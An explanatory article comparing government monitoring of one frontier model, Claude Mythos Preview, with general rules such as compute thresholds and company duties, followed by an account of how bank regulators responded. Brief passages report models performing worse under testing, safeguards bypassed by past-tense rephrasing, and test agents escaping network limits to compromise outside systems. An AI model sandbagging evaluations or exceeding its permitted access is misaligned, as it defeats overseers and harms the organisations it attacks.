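# Government monitoring of one AI company's model, compared with general rules

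## What it means to monitor one model, and what the general rules are

Governments oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. In single-model monitoring, public bodies follow, question, test or restrict one named company's model because of that model's release or behaviour. With a general rule, a legislature or regulator sets a requirement in advance for every developer or model that meets a stated description. The choice between them became pressing in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, and regulators on several continents turned their attention to it.

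### Frontier models

Both approaches deal mostly with frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Definitions of "near" vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The European Union's AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones on record (*Recital 111*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Both standards change as the field advances, so a model can stop counting as a frontier model even if it hasn't changed.

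A model gains its abilities through training, which adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside it until it scores well on a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. Because developers do not specify each ability, capabilities are hard to predict even for the people who run the training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called this the "unexpected capabilities problem" well before Mythos.

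Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic, their employer, did not explicitly train the model to attack software, and that the skill was a by-product of general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided. They had earlier asked Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control of a machine) for a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. It produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when they repeated the experiment.

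Extrapolating from earlier models would also have underestimated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well past even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

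Tests after training reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it. As Bengio and colleagues describe, a model can use shortcuts to pass a multiple-choice test, and in experiments some models have performed worse when they were being tested. Testers also cannot think of everything that users will try. Researchers have got past a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help, just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. European lawmakers acknowledged in the recital that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only once it is on the market.

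### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Users did not need security expertise to get such results. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no formal security training who asked the model in the evening to find a way to break into a remote machine and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

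Outsiders could check only a little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of the withheld findings so that anyone can later confirm the documents existed in April. Contractors had by then reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them. That is encouraging, but 198 is a small part of "thousands", and Anthropic hired the contractors. Better evidence came from outside the company. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports a step up over earlier frontier models, most of all in simulated multi-stage attacks.

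Anthropic gave out restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven partner organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, received the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The programme was meant to give defenders a head start before other developers had models with the same skills. Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. On 6 October 2026 it opened a larger programme with three tiers of access for security professionals, and Glasswing's members are moving into one of those tiers.

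The dates matter for judging how governments performed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement of Mythos Preview, records that staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of the model. Government organisations were among the outside testers, so some officials saw it well before others did. A footnote states that the decision to hold the model back did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic restricted the model by its own judgement, and a different company with the same model and policy could have released it.

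### The steps of monitoring, from lightest to most forceful

Monitoring one model can mean anything from reading about it to taking it off the market. The lightest step is to follow the news. The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic's Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's markets regulator, who said in April 2026 that it was "closely monitoring" Anthropic's Mythos. Following the news requires no legal power, only staff who understand what they read, but it reveals only what the company has chosen to publish. Developers keep private much of what they know about the data they used, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests.

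Officials who want more information can question the developer or its customers. A developer may well answer voluntarily, but officials need a statute to compel an answer. For example, *Article 91* of the AI Act (European Commission edition) lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, so it has to know roughly what it is looking for.

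Customers are often easier to regulate because many of them are already supervised, meaning that officials oversee particular firms continuously and can examine them and, usually, order changes. A bank regulator can ask a bank how it would withstand an attack by a model like Mythos, and in April the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. The regulator's authority over a bank does not extend to the company that built the model.

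Testing requires the model and people skilled enough to get the most out of it. The version they test also matters. Anthropic's system card mentions a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which the company used for some of its own risk assessments. If testers have only the ordinary version and it refuses a dangerous request, they learn something about the safeguards but little about whether the model could do what they asked. A user might still get it to do so with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

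Governments gain access to AI models either with the company's consent or by law. Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to let the US government examine their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access to new models*. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 92* describes a power to evaluate a particular model through its programming interface or source code, and to appoint independent experts to do so. That power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Testing is most useful with pre-release access, which lets a government test a model before the public or most customers can use it.

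Test results also go out of date. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, about a month after the launch. The newer version completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts, so an official still relying on the April result in May would have been wrong about what the model could do.

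Asking for a delay comes next in force. Officials need to know that a release is coming and have some reason for concern, but they need no legal power to ask. The US government has turned the request into a procedure. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not use the word "delay", but in practice a company that takes part must either hold a finished model for those days or hand over one that is not quite finished. The order also rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, so a developer that prefers not to wait can decline.

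The last step is to order a restriction, which takes more than goodwill. Officials need a legal power that covers the product, and they need evidence that will survive a challenge. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Act's penalties back the request. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole Union. It would therefore have trouble using Article 93 without the power to test models.

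### Three kinds of general rule

A capability trigger is a general rule that applies once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Executive Order 14409 contains a weak one. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, designates a model a "covered frontier model" when its cyber abilities pass a threshold on a classified benchmark, but the designation leads only to an invitation to cooperate. AI companies have written stronger triggers for themselves. In a typical "if-then" commitment, a developer promises to add security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

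A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for capability. Under the AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that developers' own frameworks use capability thresholds, while regulators have relied on compute as a proxy. One advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists, when capabilities can't yet be tested.

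The amount of computing used to train a model is still only a proxy for risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that risk rises gradually, while a threshold takes effect at a single point. If the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a model trained with 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> falls outside the rule, and one trained with 2% more falls inside it. Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing thresholds and finds none that imposes a duty based on this later computing.

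A general duty is an obligation on developers, such as assessing risks or reporting incidents, that is not tied to a particular model. For example, California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

The same California law combines the three. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, uses a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that defines the capability thresholds by which they will recognise a model that could cause a catastrophe. Compute therefore determines who comes under the law, and the duties are general but include a capability trigger whose level each company sets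 for itself.

European law combines general rules with decisions about individual models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the compute threshold is only a shortcut to that finding. A company whose model exceeds the threshold may try to show that the model is not that capable, and the Commission may designate a model by its own decision, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

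### Where the two approaches part

Regulators enforce general rules one company at a time, even though the rules cover many. When the European Commission evaluates a model under the AI Act, it sends a letter to one provider and has that provider's model tested. To the provider, this may be hard to distinguish from single-model monitoring.

The two approaches differ in what triggers regulation and whom it binds. Suppose a rival finishes a model as capable as Mythos Preview a month later and announces nothing. If a general rule covers the model, the rival must already produce the required reports and assessments, even if no official has heard of it. Under single-model monitoring, the rival has no such obligations until somebody notices the model. The boundary blurs in some cases, most obviously when an official designates models one by one under a general law, but it is clear enough to sort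 most of them. The merits of each approach depend largely on the answers to five questions.

1. Did officials act in time? The clock should start when the dangerous ability existed, which for Mythos Preview means February at the latest, and not when the newspapers found out.
2. Did they have access? Some officials handle the model, perhaps without its safeguards, while others have only the company's description of it.
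3. Could they force a change, or did the outcome depend on the developer's consent?
4. Did they treat like companies alike? The fair comparison is with developers whose models could do much the same things at much the same time.
5. Were the reasons public? Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU's published criteria for classification. Secrecy may be sensible when the test describes how to attack a computer network, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether officials drew the line in the same place for everyone.

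## The arguments for watching single models, for capability rules and for duties on companies

Lawmakers faced a version of this choice long before AI. They can spell out in advance what the law forbids, or state a broad aim and leave officials and judges to work out later what it required. Much of the argument over Mythos is about when the benefits of each method outweigh its drawbacks.

### When a rule is worth writing

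Later writers build on the economic analysis in *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992). Kaplow calls a law a rule if its content is set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard gets its content afterwards, as when a court decides whether a driver went too fast for the weather. Rules usually take more work to create, because somebody has to settle the details in advance, but they tend to take less work to use, because drivers don't have to guess what a court would think and courts don't have to work out the answer each time. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often.

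Kaplow also argues that if people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose requirements become clear only after they act. He treats complexity separately, since a rule can be simple or elaborate.

Single-model monitoring resembles a standard, because officials decide how to respond to a model once it exists. But a standard is a law that binds everyone, while monitoring may involve no law at all. Some general rules for AI would also be standards in Kaplow's sense. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the example of a principle that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", which would bind every developer without specifying what they must do.

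A small formula captures the trade-off in cost. Suppose that a rule costs F to write and r to apply to each model, and that reviewing a model without a rule costs c. For n models the rule costs F + rn and case-by-case review costs cn, so the rule is cheaper when

n > F / (c − r).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that F = 100, r = 2 and c = 12. The two methods then break even at 10 models. At 20 models, the rule costs 140 and case-by-case review costs 240. But if the technology changes and the rule is obsolete after five models, the government has spent 110 on it and could have reviewed all five for 60. A government that had to write a new rule for every five models would spend 440 on 20 models.

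The number of models is well above ten. About 24 models had used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training by the end of 2024, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). These counts do not prove that rules are better, because the break-even point of ten depends on invented costs. The total also matters less than how many models a rule can handle before it needs rewriting.

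The formula covers only administrative costs, and harm could easily exceed them. Suppose officials who review case by case overlook some dangerous models, and the resulting harm adds an average of 15 to the cost of each model. The break-even point then falls from ten models to four if the rule catches every dangerous model, but stays at ten if the rule misses just as much. Counting harm therefore favors a rule only if the rule leads to fewer mistakes than case-by-case review, and a badly drawn rule may lead to more.

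The formula also leaves out the value of guidance to developers, who can read a rule while they are still planning a model. The US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models gave other developers very little guidance, because the government had neither published the order nor stated its legal basis, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) records.

### Watching a single model

Single-model monitoring makes most sense when nobody knows in advance what a general rule should require. Anthropic did not set out to train a model that attacks software, and a legislator drafting a cyber rule in 2025 would have had to guess how good such a model would be a year later. Officials can also learn many of the important facts only by looking at the particular model. These include which weaknesses it finds, whether its safeguards hold, who already has it, and how long maintainers of the affected software need to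 make repairs.

Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. The governor vetoed it that September, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks the longer it computes before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. If SB 1047 had become law, it would therefore have failed to cover an important model from the start.

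In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) propose that developers volunteer models with new capabilities to CAISI two or three weeks before general release, because developers learn what their models can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against them. If tests showed a threat to important systems, CAISI would alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence. CISA could then use an existing fund to help local governments, companies and others find and fix their weaknesses. Its director could release the money only after judging that a specific, significant incident was likely and imminent. Test results for a particular model might meet that condition, but general worry about AI would not.

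Helen Toner of Georgetown University makes a similar suggestion in a press article that the advocacy group Encode reposted. She thinks CISA should obviously have had early access to Mythos so it could help coordinate the defence of critical infrastructure. She also thinks that advising officials before a release may work better than giving them a veto.

A voluntary arrangement depends on the developer. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls Anthropic's restraint responsible but notes that little would compel the next developer to do the same. But Ball and Frazier reply that companies have good reasons to take part. None of them wants to explain a wave of cyberattacks after skipping a federal test, and cooperating may help them avoid a mandatory scheme. Ball and Frazier also doubt that the president could order such tests under existing law.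 The most likely basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry towards defence needs and gather information about supply chains. They find no clear authority in it to make a company hand over a model.

Their prediction about cooperation has held up fairly well. According to SecureWorld, by May 2026 every major US frontier developer had agreed to voluntary testing before release. This largely answers ARI's argument where American companies keep control of their models. It is a much weaker answer for foreign developers, or for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once every large company takes part, the arrangement also begins to resemble a general rule, except that any company can leave.

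### Rules that depend on what a model can do

A rule triggered by a model's dangerous capabilities would not depend on goodwill, and it would target the danger directly. A law could require strong safeguards for any model able to take over a corporate network, whoever made it, and exempt a huge model that lacks the ability.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, recommends matching a threshold to its purpose. It compares this with US law on children's products, which limits lead in accessible parts to 100 parts per million and relies on laboratory tests to measure it. Outsiders can repeat a capability test on a finished model, but they may be unable to check how much computing went into training it.

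Timing is a problem because a developer gets test results only once there is a model to test, which is too late for any duty about how to train it. Belfield (2024) adds in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a system can do only after its release, when it may already have caused serious harm or been stolen.

 

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the worse problem that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings new duties. The public relies on these companies for much of what it knows about the risks. A company can also interpret its own results generously. ARI describes an allegation that OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework, then released it without some of the safeguards that critics thought the rating required.

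A legislature could fix much of this by making the tests compulsory regardless of their results and having someone other than the developer run them. It would then have to decide which developers to test before anyone knows what their models can do, so it would still need a second criterion, such as computing power or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a trigger for clearly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if legislators are cautious. Their doubts are most convincing for traits such as deception, which researchers do not yet agree how to measure. It is easier to establish whether a model can break into a simulated network.

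Even then, the result depends on more than the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe three ways to get more out of a model without retraining it from scratch: let it compute for longer, build better software around it, or give it restricted material such as classified data. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools for reading and debugging code, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. A test of the model alone could easily have missed that ability. Testers can ask what a person with a given budget and amount of time could get the model to do, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate everything. This difficulty affects single-model monitoring just as much, because it also relies on testing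 before release.

### Rules that depend on computing power

Governments can apply a compute threshold before a model exists to test. Training a frontier model takes months and a large share of a company's computing power, in data centres that are expensive and hard to hide. Belfield expected only a few companies to train such models, once or twice a year each, and thought compliance would cost them little compared with training. Smaller developers would not have to comply. Computing power was also once a fairly good predictor of a model's ability. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could use "scaling laws", the regular relationship between training resources and performance, to estimate roughly what kind of advance was coming.

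Belfield made his case conditional on that relationship continuing, and Caputo already saw evidence that it was weakening. Goemans and colleagues cite a small Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, that performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers found a better way to use computing power when generating its answers. Developers can also stay under a threshold by adapting a smaller trained model or reusing parts of existing ones, two techniques that *Beyond Training* lists.

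Counting the operations is difficult. Developers now train models partly on text that other models produce, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the computing used to produce that text. They raise the same question about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that continue learning after release. If two states answer differently, the law could cover a model in only one of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators rely on figures developers report about themselves and have no independent technical means of checking them. It also estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the frontier.

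Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a first screen need not be accurate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* roughly agrees, suggesting that if legislators use training compute at all, it may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. When the threshold covers a model needlessly, the result is one unnecessary check, but a model like o1-mini would fall below the threshold and never get that closer look.

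### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which places duties on a company because of its size or activity, rather than trying to identify the right models to regulate. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do, and legislators without technical training can keep track of the companies.

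Company-wide duties also cover conduct unrelated to a model's release. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolish an internal safety procedure. It might use a powerful model in-house to trade on financial markets, or combine dozens of small models, each below every threshold, into one capable system. Officials who act only when a dangerous new product appears would miss all of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight when internal controls fail. Regulating drugs one at a time makes more sense, because what the maker does next rarely makes a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory.

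Duties on companies are also easier to draft. Developers constantly adjust models they have already released, which makes it hard to define a "new" model. Instead of reporting on each new model, a company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found in the systems it is training, storing or selling, and report major decisions in between.

A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* raises a more serious objection. It advises against generic thresholds based on company size, because small developers such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models, while a large firm in another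 industry may only be experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would exclude the large firm that is only experimenting, but it would still miss a developer that reaches the frontier on a small budget.

A focus on the leading companies also misses dangerous abilities that have spread beyond them. ARI says abilities can spread through published research, open-weight releases and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier, though they think the leading companies would still need special attention.

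The duties may also be too weak. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that existing frameworks agree on matters such as assessing risks and publishing safety plans. But ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law requires those safety practices to be adequate, and says that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own commitments. This objection is more to what the duties now require than to placing them on companies. Duties on companies could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

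A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, would have a self-regulatory organisation write rules for all frontier developers. The rules would have the force of law, and developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. People who know the technology might update such rules faster than a legislature could, but critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation.

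### What officials happen to notice

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) make the fullest argument against improvised monitoring in *The Next Mythos Moments*, published in July 2026, shortly after the US government had restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and then relented. They call the danger "governance by streetlight". Officials with no settled process deal with whatever comes to their attention, on thin evidence and under political pressure, and anything a developer conceals goes unregulated. Models that a company uses only internally are especially easy to miss.

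The next step in the argument concerns companies' incentives to report dangers. Suppose a company finds that its unreleased model could help people make biological weapons. If no law requires it to tell the government, and it has just seen a competitor lose the right to sell a model, its executives may hesitate to report this. The government would then lose time it needs to prepare. A few weeks may have been enough for software companies to repair flaws that Mythos found, but making vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take far longer.

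Leicht and Phillips-Robins offer this as a prediction and name no company that has kept such a finding secret. Later events give it mixed support. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and reported three cases, later four, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Both companies came forward after the June restrictions, which counts against the prediction. But the incidents had affected outsiders, so they would have been harder to keep secret than a capability that only the developer had seen.

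A general reporting duty would help with part of the problem, because it would cover companies that officials are not watching and make it illegal for a company to stay silent. But the same incidents show that such a duty achieves little unless companies must also look for problems. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If a 15-day deadline like California's ran from that understanding, it would have started about two months after the first signs. Anthropic found its own cases only after another company's disclosure prompted a search.

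A law that covers only incidents would not apply to the company in the biological example, because nothing has happened yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on new capabilities, which would cover this case if the company had run the tests.

Companies may also fail to comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence of low reporting rates for adverse vaccine reactions even where reporting is mandatory. It suggests that reporting works better when everyone shares an interest in fixing the problem, or when the law protects those who report. US aviation, for instance, offers limited immunity from enforcement to encourage people to report safety problems. An AI law could likewise guarantee that a prompt report will not itself bring a penalty. But it could hardly guarantee that a dangerous model will stay on sale, so companies would still have some incentive not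 to report. Governments also need staff to read the reports. By one estimate in the California report, handling mandatory cyber-incident reports at CISA would cost billions of dollars over ten years.

### Defences and ordinary law

Some argue that governments should focus less on controlling models and more on protecting what models could damage. Holding back one model delays the danger only for a limited time if competitors will soon match it. Fixing a flaw protects against every model, including foreign ones and those no official has noticed. For biology, Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. Ball and Ramakrishnan think massive spending on stronger infrastructure would be amply justified if dangerous abilities spread widely.

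Existing law covers much of the harm that people might do with AI. Fraud is still illegal when a model writes the email, and US courts can apply the ordinary duty of reasonable care to developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that agencies may be able to deal with many AI risks under their existing powers. Relying on existing law also avoids the burden of new rules for every use. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, required businesses above a certain size to assess AI systems that influence decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its wording could have covered an employer who only posted a job advertisement on social media.

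But ordinary law mostly acts after harm has occurred, and lawsuits can do little to remedy an epidemic. Defences have to be ready beforehand, and many of the small businesses and local governments that Ball and Frazier worry about lack the skills and money to protect themselves. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible. Goemans and colleagues therefore treat resilience as a complement to oversight of models and companies. Defenders need to know which abilities new models will have, and developers are usually the first to find out. Defenders will probably also need frontier models themselves. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, for example, used Mythos to find flaws in their own software.

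## Financial regulators and Claude Mythos

Banks run on large amounts of software, some of it decades old, and regulators examine banks all year round. These regulators were among the first public bodies to react to Mythos. Because they supervise banks and not AI developers, they could press banks to repair their systems but had no say over when Anthropic released the model, what safeguards it added or who could use it.

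### Meetings and statements in April

US officials acted first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or "Fed"), met privately with the heads of large US banks on 7–8 April, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April. The meeting was easier to arrange because the bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry board meeting. The Next Web reports that the only major bank chief who could not attend was Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the one bank that already had the model. The officials warned the banks but gave no orders, and the Treasury promised more sessions.

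South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service met security officials from financial firms on 13 April. The country's Financial Services Commission reportedly held an emergency meeting with banks and insurers two days later, according to Republic World's *Regulators Monitor Anthropic's Mythos For Banking Risks*.

Finance ministers and central bankers were in the United States that week for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told an audience in New York that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its members discussed Mythos in Washington, and the FSB began collecting what each of them knew to share with the others. Claims Journal's *Global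 Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, was calmer and said there was no immediate attack or crisis.

The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), called Anthropic a responsible company but did not think any governance framework existed for such models.

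On 17 April, ten days after Mythos was announced, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued a written advisory to every financial institution it regulates. The advisory named two models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had just begun sharing with selected security specialists. MAS expected other companies to produce similar models and warned that access might not stay restricted, according to Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI Driven Threats* (2026). MAS was therefore already treating Mythos as an early member of a class of models.

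Other authorities said less. Australia's markets regulator, which had said it was monitoring Mythos, told financial firms to "be on the front foot", which is too vague for an examiner to check. In Britain, a standing group of authorities, firms and government security experts met to discuss the new models. Its co-chairs, the Bank of England and the industry body UK Finance, said the industry was "prepared for these developments" (Insurance Journal, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Bailey's comments a few days earlier, although a statement written jointly with the industry was likely to be reassuring.

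### Letters to banks

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), Canada's banking regulator, emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers on 29 April. It gave Mythos as an example of models that "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", meaning that banks would have less time to fix a flaw before somebody exploited it. The public learned of the email only in July, after Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* that some of OSFI's advice is still secret because officials blacked out parts of the email.

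The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, published a letter the next day. Much of it came from a study of large firms that APRA did in late 2025, before Mythos was public. The study found that boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and that firms were fixing security weaknesses too slowly. Only one paragraph of the letter concerned attacks with models "such as Anthropic Mythos". APRA (2026) described its rules as "technology and vendor agnostic" and threatened enforcement against firms that handled AI risks badly. APRA said in the accompanying press release that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage".

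In May the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement about frontier models in general. According to a footnote, the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations", only to collect and reinforce existing ones.

The ECB, which directly supervises the eurozone's largest banks, called them in during the last week of May and wrote to their chief executives on 7 July. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, named no model in the letter and described a lasting change in cyber threats rather than "a risk tied to any single tool". In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October with resources, responsibilities and dates. ECB staff would monitor each bank's progress, compare the plans and share what they learned with all the banks.

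These documents give similar advice, but its force varies. The table includes MAS's advice as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Mythos Leads Global Bank Regulators to Call For Increased Vigilance*.

| Document | Models named | Main advice to banks | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS advisory, 17 April | Mythos, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Find and close weaknesses; install security patches on time | Advice |
| OSFI email, 29 April | Mythos | Use "sound practices" to find and reduce risks faster | Advice, partly secret |
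| APRA letter, 30 April | Mythos | Patch promptly; test AI-written code; prepare to replace AI suppliers | Existing rules and a threat of enforcement |
| UK joint statement, May | None | Repair more flaws, faster; automate where suitable; consider insurance | Existing rules |
| ECB letter, 7 July | None | Protect internet-facing systems first; replace outdated technology | Existing rules and a dated plan |

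The ECB's plan comes closest to a new requirement, and it is based on an older general rule, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets technology standards for financial firms. The Bank of England deliberately avoided public deadlines. Canepa reported for Reuters that an official presenting the Bank's Financial Stability Report in July said the work was "not about issuing edicts" but about sharing knowledge of weaknesses.

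In May the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks so that they could work on their defences. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites people familiar with the decision, who said examiners were still in contact with the banks. The ECB made a smaller concession, postponing its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027.

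Such pauses make sense if the same few experts both answer examiners and repair software. They also leave officials with less independent information when they need it most. The ECB reduced this problem by asking for action plans in the meantime. If the American agencies asked for anything similar, they did not announce it.

### What pressure on banks can achieve

Bank supervisors can influence security in great detail. The annex to Buch's letter discusses which systems to repair first and how to divide a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others. It also covers whether banks have enough staff to install many more patches, and how to rehearse an attack that spreads through a supplier. A software company or hospital without such a supervisor might never receive a letter like this or a follow-up visit.

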